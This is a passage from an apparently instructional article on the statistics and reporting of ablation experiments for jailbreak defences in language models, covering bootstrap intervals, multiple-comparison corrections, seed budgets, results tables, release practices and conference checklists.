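For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's share of unsafe responses from the trained model's share. To bootstrap the intervals, they drew 200 prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the average difference, and did this 5,000 times. Each draw kept a prompt's responses from all the models together, which preserves the pairing.

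The 1,600 responses per model aren't all independent, because eight come from each prompt. Suppose a model always answers the same fifth of the prompts and never answers the rest. Sampling eight responses per prompt then gives no more information than sampling one, and the standard error of the ASR with 200 prompts is 2.8 points. If the model instead has a 20% chance of answering each prompt, all 1,600 responses are independent and the standard error is 1 point. Resampling whole prompts estimates the standard error correctly in both cases.

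Latif and colleagues sampled so many responses because testing with one response per prompt had given inconsistent results. They had tested the same four models twice this way, always choosing the most likely next token, which should give the same text each time. But at most 1 in 100 responses matched exactly, probably because small rounding differences on the GPU changed a token partway through. The GRPO model was 3 points less safe than the original model in the first test and 5.5 points safer in the second. When they had the judge grade the second set of responses five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 98.7% of its decisions, so the judge wasn't the main cause of the difference between tests.

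Each trained arm has only one training run, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge. The ES and ESPG arms differ only in the pull towards the original weights, so comparing them is a clean ablation of that pull. The difference between them was 3.81 points, with an interval from 1.63 to 6.13. If a new training seed would move each trained model by 2 points, as estimated from Chang and colleagues' models, the margin of error on that difference would grow from about 2.3 to 6.0 points, and the interval would easily include zero. ESPG's advantage over the original model would be 5.5 ± 4.4 points, which still excludes zero, partly because the original is a fixed model with no training seed to vary. The 2-point estimate comes from different models and a different kind of training, so only repeated runs can settle this.

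### Correcting for several comparisons

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If none of the three arms had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 14%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For Latif and colleagues' table, the corrected threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and ESPG's p-value is below it.

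The correction accounts for chance only in the comparisons included in it. Latif and colleagues had tested earlier versions on the same 200 prompts, and those tests aren't among the three comparisons counted. ESPG's result would remain significant even after correcting for 50 comparisons. But they may have chosen this version because it happened to suit these prompts, and only a test on new prompts could check for that.

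An ablation with eight arms has 28 pairs. Correcting for all of them lowers the significance threshold to 0.0018 and makes real effects hard to detect. It's better to decide before training starts which one or two comparisons the claim depends on, correct for those, and present the rest as exploratory. A researcher who tests the 80 attacks with both judges and reports the better result has also made two comparisons, so the threshold is 0.025. HarmBench's p-value of 0.0007 is well below that.

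Results close to a significance threshold deserve little weight, whichever side they fall on. Latif and colleagues also compared one Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. The bootstrap interval for the increase in unsafe answers was 0.06 to 3.44 points, which just excludes zero, while McNemar's test gave p = 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both methods are reasonable, so researchers could have called the same data significant or not depending on which one they chose.

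### Why interactions need more runs

An interaction takes more runs to measure than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences, and each of the four arms adds its noise in full. Consider the loss and the features at the baseline's compute in the running example. Let a = 20% be the ASR of the published baseline, b = 18% with only the new loss, c = 16% with only the new features and d = 10% with both. If each arm has r independent runs with variance σ², the variances are:

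| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the loss with the old features | a − b | 2 points | 2σ²/r |
| Main effect of the loss | [(a − b) + (c − d)]/2 | 4 points | σ²/r |
| Interaction | (c − d) − (a − b) | 4 points | 4σ²/r |

The main effect and the interaction are the same size here, but the interaction's standard error is twice as large. With σ = 2 points and three runs per arm, the main effect is 4 ± 1.2 points (one standard error) and the interaction is 4 ± 2.3. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many runs, or 12 per arm. At 20 minutes each, those 48 runs take 16 hours instead of 4. An interaction half the size of the main effect would need 16 times as many runs to be as many standard errors from zero as the main effect is with three runs per arm.

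Defining the interaction as half this quantity halves both the estimate and its standard error, so the interaction is no easier to detect. Running all eight arms with three runs each does help, because averaging over both levels of compute halves the variance of the main effect and of the interaction. The interaction's variance is still four times the main effect's.

An experiment with only three runs per arm can often support the claim that the new loss helps on average, but not the claim that it works better with the new features than without them.

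### Spending a small budget

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that reproducibility checklists cover reporting seeds but don't specify how many runs are enough. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 and considers 30 comfortable. The number needed depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. The next table gives the 95% margin of error using Student's t distribution, assuming that the difference between two arms has a standard deviation of 3 points across pairs of runs.

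| Pairs of training runs | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | ±27 points |
| 3 | ±7.5 points |
| 5 | ±3.7 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points |

Two pairs of runs are nearly useless because they give so little information about the size of the noise. Going from three pairs to five halves the margin of error. Three seeds can still reveal an unstable ranking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the same variant of a method came first with all three seeds on only 9 of 34 measures.

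When the budget is small, most of the seeds should go to the comparison that tests the paper's main claim. If that claim is that the new loss improves the complete defence, the comparison is between the complete defence with the new loss (6%) and with the old one (10%). Five seeds for each of the eight arms take about 33 GPU-hours of training and measure the 4-point difference to within 3.7 points. Ten seeds for each of the two arms being compared and two for each of the others take about 35 GPU-hours and measure it to within 2.1 points. The researcher has to choose the comparison beforehand. If the choice is based on a first round of single runs, the final estimate should leave those runs out, because an arm that looks good in the first round may just have had a lucky seed.

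Giving both arms the same seeds takes no extra compute. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends it because random variation that the two arms share cancels out when their results are compared. The benefit may be small. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same starting weights or the same data order, the resulting models were no more similar in which jailbreaks worked on them than models that shared neither. Models from short fine-tuning runs may stay more similar. The code should use separate random generators for the data order, the adapters and any simulated attacks. Otherwise, an arm that draws extra random numbers for its attacks will also train on its examples in a different order.

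Attacks can use more compute than training, and each new copy of a defence needs its own attacks. A researcher with enough compute for 80 attacks per arm can train five copies, each with its own seed, and attack each copy with a different 16 of the 80 requests instead of attacking one copy with all 80. The number of attacks stays the same, but the average covers five training seeds. The other arm should use the same split so that the requests remain paired.

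Smaller models are useful for screening. A researcher can train all eight arms on a 1-billion-parameter model with many seeds, drop the arms that clearly do worse, and train the rest at full size. But the ranking may change with scale. Consistency training on outputs stopped more jailbreaks than consistency training on activations at both sizes in each of the two Gemma families, but the advantage of new optimisers over AdamW shrank as models grew. Circuit breakers worked on Llama and barely worked on a Qwen model of similar size, so a small model from another family is a particularly risky substitute.

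Testing the decisive contrast at two small model sizes before screening anything else gives some warning of misleading small-model results. If the gap between the two arms shrinks or changes sign from one size to the next by more than variation between seeds can explain, results from the small models aren't a reliable basis for choosing which arms to drop.

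## What to report so that others can check the claim

To check whether a new loss works, a reader has to find two arms that differ only in the loss. Listing every factor for every arm in the results table makes it easy to find such a pair, which is often impossible when the rows are just called "baseline" and "ours".

### A results table with one row per arm

The table below does this for six arms of the running example, with invented figures. Set A is the baseline's published training data, 1× is the baseline's training compute, and MT-Bench measures usefulness. A real paper should give the compute in FLOP.

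| Arm | Loss | Features | Data | Compute | Search trials | Seeds | ASR (%) | Over-refusal | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, released | Old | Old | A, 1 pass | 1× | Unknown | 1 | 20 ± 4 | 4.1% | 7.9 |
| Baseline, retrained | Old | Old | A, 1 pass | 1× | 20 | 5 | 20 ± 2.5 | 4.0% | 7.9 |
| Baseline, longer training | Old | Old | A, 4 passes | 4× | 20 | 5 | 13 ± 2.5 | 4.2% | 7.8 |
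| Full method, old features | New | Old | A, 4 passes | 4× | 20 | 5 | 11 ± 2.5 | 4.1% | 7.8 |
| Full method, old loss | Old | New | A, 4 passes | 4× | 20 | 10 | 10 ± 1.4 | 3.9% | 7.9 |
| Full method | New | New | A, 4 passes | 4× | 20 | 10 | 6 ± 1.4 | 4.0% | 7.8 |

A paper has to say which source of variation its margins of error reflect. The ± figures are 95% margins. For the retrained arms, they reflect variation between training seeds, which has a standard deviation of 2 points. The released baseline is a single model, so its margin reflects only the choice of 400 test requests.

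Each column guards against a different mistake:

| Column | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | Crediting the features or the compute with the effect of a new loss |
| Features | Crediting the new loss with a gain from reading better layers |
| Data | Crediting the method with the effect of better training examples |
| Compute | Crediting the new parts with the 7 points that the old defence gains from longer training |
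| Search trials | Crediting the method with the effect of more tuning |
| Seeds | Crediting the method with one lucky training run |
| ASR with its margin | Treating a difference that chance could explain as an effect |
| Over-refusal | Crediting the defence with recognising attacks when it refuses more of everything |
| MT-Bench | Crediting the defence with safety when it has damaged the model's answers |

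In the HARC comparison, a data column would have shown that circuit breakers and the new defence were trained on different harmful text. The column looks redundant here because every arm uses set A.

The paper should also give a margin of error for each difference it relies on. Krishnamachari points out that the intervals for two results can overlap even when the difference between the results is significant. In the table, the interval for the longer-trained baseline (10.5 to 15.5) overlaps the one for the full method with the old loss (8.6 to 11.4). But the difference between the two results is 3 points with a margin of about 2.5, so the interval for the difference excludes zero.

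### Choosing four or five arms

The last five rows are the ones to train when a team can't afford all eight combinations of loss, features and compute. I would rank them in this order:

1. The retrained baseline, because every other comparison depends on it.
2. The baseline with as much compute as the full method. This arm needs no new code and may show that there is little left to explain.
3. The full method.
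4. The full method with the old loss, if the main claim is about the loss. If the claim is about the features, the arm with the old features comes fourth.
5. The other arm from step 4.

The first four arms show that the full method beats the old defence by 7 points at equal compute, and that the new loss lowers the ASR by 4 points when the new features and extra compute are in place. Adding compute first, then the features, then the loss splits the 14-point improvement into 7, 3 and 4 points respectively, but the split could differ under the other five possible orders.

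With only four arms, the team can't tell whether the new loss helps with the old features. The fifth arm suggests a gain of 2 points, with a margin of about 3. It also completes the four combinations of loss and features at four times the compute, so the team can estimate how the two interact. That estimate is also 2 points with a margin of about 3, so the team can't tell from this experiment whether the loss works better with the new features.

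Five arms still don't test the new loss and features at the baseline's compute, so that would be the best sixth arm to add. An ASR of 10% in that arm would show that the new defence beats the longer-trained baseline with a quarter of the compute.

### Matching the wording to the arms

Three claims that sound alike need different arms:

| Claim | Arms needed | Acceptable sentence | Overstated sentence |
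| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The method outperforms | Retrained baseline and full method | "With four times the compute, the new defence had an ASR of 6%, against 20% for the retrained baseline." | "Our new loss cuts successful attacks by 70%." |
| The loss outperforms | All eight arms, to compare the losses in every setting | "The new loss had a lower average ASR in all four settings, by 2 to 6 points." | "The new loss is a better way to train jailbreak defences." |
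| The loss helps given these features | Full method with each loss | "With the new features and four times the compute, the new loss lowered the ASR by 4 points (95% interval 1.9 to 6.1)." | "The new loss lowers the ASR by 4 points." |

The last overstated sentence is the easiest to miss, because the number is correct and only the conditions are missing.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for AI research agents, includes an exercise in which the agent gets a draft ablation table, with its configurations and logs, and has to write the accompanying paragraph. In the draft, the baseline scores 61.2, and adding modules A, B and C in turn raises the score to 66.2, 67.2 and 67.7. The intended message is that A gives the largest gain and that B and C add smaller improvements on top of A. If the scores match the logs, that's a fair description of these steps. The table doesn't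 support the claim "Module A matters most", because it has no arm with B or C alone, and either might also have added 5 points to the baseline.

A claim that a change makes no difference needs its own evidence. Krishnamachari recommends deciding beforehand how large a difference would still count as "the same", and then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the two losses had ended only 0.5 points apart, with a margin of error of 2.1, the interval would run from −1.6 to 2.6, and a team that had set a limit of 2 points couldn't call the losses equivalent. Similarly, if a team claims "without loss of usefulness" and accepts a drop of at most 0.2 on MT-Bench, the whole interval for the drop has to stay below 0.2.

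### Naming the decisive comparison before the runs

Researchers who measure many things can easily end up emphasising whichever result looks best. Krishnamachari therefore advises them to choose one primary metric before the experiment and to report the secondary ones even if they are unflattering. For the running example, a plan could be four lines in a dated public file:

- **Comparison:** the full method with the new loss against the full method with the old loss, using ten paired seeds.
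- **Primary metric:** ASR on 400 held-out requests, with both arms set to 4% over-refusal.
- **Secondary results:** the other arms, MT-Bench and a second judge.
- **Exclusions:** runs that stop because of a hardware fault. Runs in which training diverges stay in the count.

The exclusion rule matters because a few missing runs can reverse the result of an ablation. *It's Not the Size* (2026) tested a small language model in a pipeline that plans each task, verifies the result and tries to recover from failures. The full pipeline succeeded on 20 of 24 tasks (83%). Without verification and recovery, it succeeded on 20 of the 22 tasks that were scored (91%), and run errors left the other two unscored. The paper attributes the apparent benefit of removing these stages to rate limits. But even if both unscored tasks count as failures, the shorter pipeline succeeded on 20 of 24, the same as the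 full one. These counts give no evidence that verification and recovery together improve the success rate. Readers can work this out because the table gives the number of tasks as well as the percentages.

Krishnamachari also recommends showing the main result with and without the excluded runs if excluding them changes it much. For a defence, the share of runs that diverge is worth reporting in its own right, since anyone who adopts the method will have to repeat any runs that diverge.

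### What to release

Readers can check most of the claim without retraining anything if the team releases:

- the configuration and exact commands for every arm, attack and judge;
- every search trial with its settings and validation result, including those that failed or stopped early;
- the outcome for each request, arm and seed;
- the trained weights of every arm, including the baseline as retrained.

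The search trials let readers calculate how well each method would have done with a smaller search. The outcomes for each request allow paired tests, which totals usually don't. The retrained baseline is easy to forget but may be the most useful item when results conflict. For example, with the weights of both retrained RepBend models, anyone could check in a single evaluation whether the models' refusal rates differ as much as reported.

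Storage is rarely a good reason not to release the trained weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for Llama-3-8B, applied to every linear module in layers 0 to 20, takes up about 55 MB. The adapters for all 35 retrained models behind the six-row table would fit in 2 GB.

The risk of misuse is a better reason to hold something back. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to make weights and hyperparameters accessible for outside scrutiny, but also to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, for example by having users agree to a code of conduct. Releasing a defended model adds little risk if anyone can already download the undefended version. Releasing working jailbreaks, harmful replies or models that have undergone harmful fine-tuning is more dangerous. The team can publish the request numbers, judge scores and verdicts, and share the text with researchers who apply for it. Others could then repeat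 the statistics from the public data, but someone outside the team would still have to read a sample of the replies to check the judge.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS rejects papers without a completed checklist. Its guidelines cover several of the columns in the results table:

- **Compute:** the amount for each run and an estimate of the total. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments.
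- **Tuning:** the hyperparameters and how the authors chose them.
- **Error bars:** at least for the experiments behind the main claims, with the source of the variation stated.
- **Code:** the commands and environment needed to reproduce the main results, including the baselines. Authors may decline to release code if they explain why.

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language processing, similarly asks for the compute used in all experiments, the results of hyperparameter searches (even those that stopped early), and a clear statement of whether each figure is from a single run, an average or a maximum. In its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*, NAACL also asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a search.

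Counting only the final runs can leave out most of the training compute. In the running example, at the same run times as before, the 35 final models take about 42 GPU-hours to train and the 100 search trials take another 113, so the final runs account for about a quarter of the total.

Neither the NeurIPS nor the ACL checklist includes a question about whether the baseline received as much compute or tuning as the new method. Authors could answer "yes" to every question and still compare a tuned defence with an untuned one. They can also answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS accepts the reason that error bars would take too much computation.

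Running a strong attack on every model can take too much compute. REINFORCE-GCG takes 2 GPU-hours per request, so attacking all 35 models with 80 requests each would take 5,600 GPU-hours. Dividing the 80 requests among each arm's seeds reduces this to 800, and attacking only the two decisive arms reduces it further to 320. The paper then has to report which arms faced the strong attack.

The equal-compute baseline belongs in the main results table. NeurIPS tells authors not to put critical experiments that support the main claims in an appendix. If that baseline matches the new method, the authors can submit the finding as a negative result, but NeurIPS expects such a paper to be surprising and to analyse why the result occurred.

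### AblationBench

Authors often leave out an arm that readers want. Among submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2023 to 2025, 48% had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, tested whether language models could help, using two tasks:

- **For authors:** the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. A judge compares them with those in the full paper. The set has 83 papers and 230 ablations.
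- **For reviewers:** the model reads a full ICLR submission and proposes two missing ablations. A judge compares them with what the reviewers asked for. The set has 350 submissions.

The best model, GPT-5.4, found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of the reviewers' requests when it answered a single prompt. About a third of its proposals matched in each task. Running it as an agent with tools to inspect the paper's files made little difference. GPT-5.4 is no longer current, so newer models may score higher.

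Ten doctoral students also tried the task, each on one paper. Their F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4, mainly because more of their proposals matched. The students chose their papers from a list of 15, so they may have picked familiar subjects.

Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 proposals from GPT-5.4 and found that 58 matched the paper and only 7 of the other 47 were still valuable. The scoring is less certain, because the judge, a majority vote of three language models, agreed only moderately with human annotators.

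The models were better at suggesting that a component be removed than replaced, and they often proposed changes to hyperparameters instead. This matters for comparisons with a published baseline, because putting the old loss back into a new defence is a replacement. The task's annotators also left out baseline comparisons and any experiment that a paper didn't call an ablation, so a high score wouldn't show that a model would suggest training the baseline for longer.

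*Act As a Real Researcher* includes a later test, closer to an audit, in which an agent inspects 150 experiment logs, identifies the missing ablation configurations, and judges whether the authors left them out to favour their claims. An auditor of the six-row table would notice that three of the eight combinations are missing. The dated plan would help show whether the team had planned to skip them or dropped them after seeing the results.
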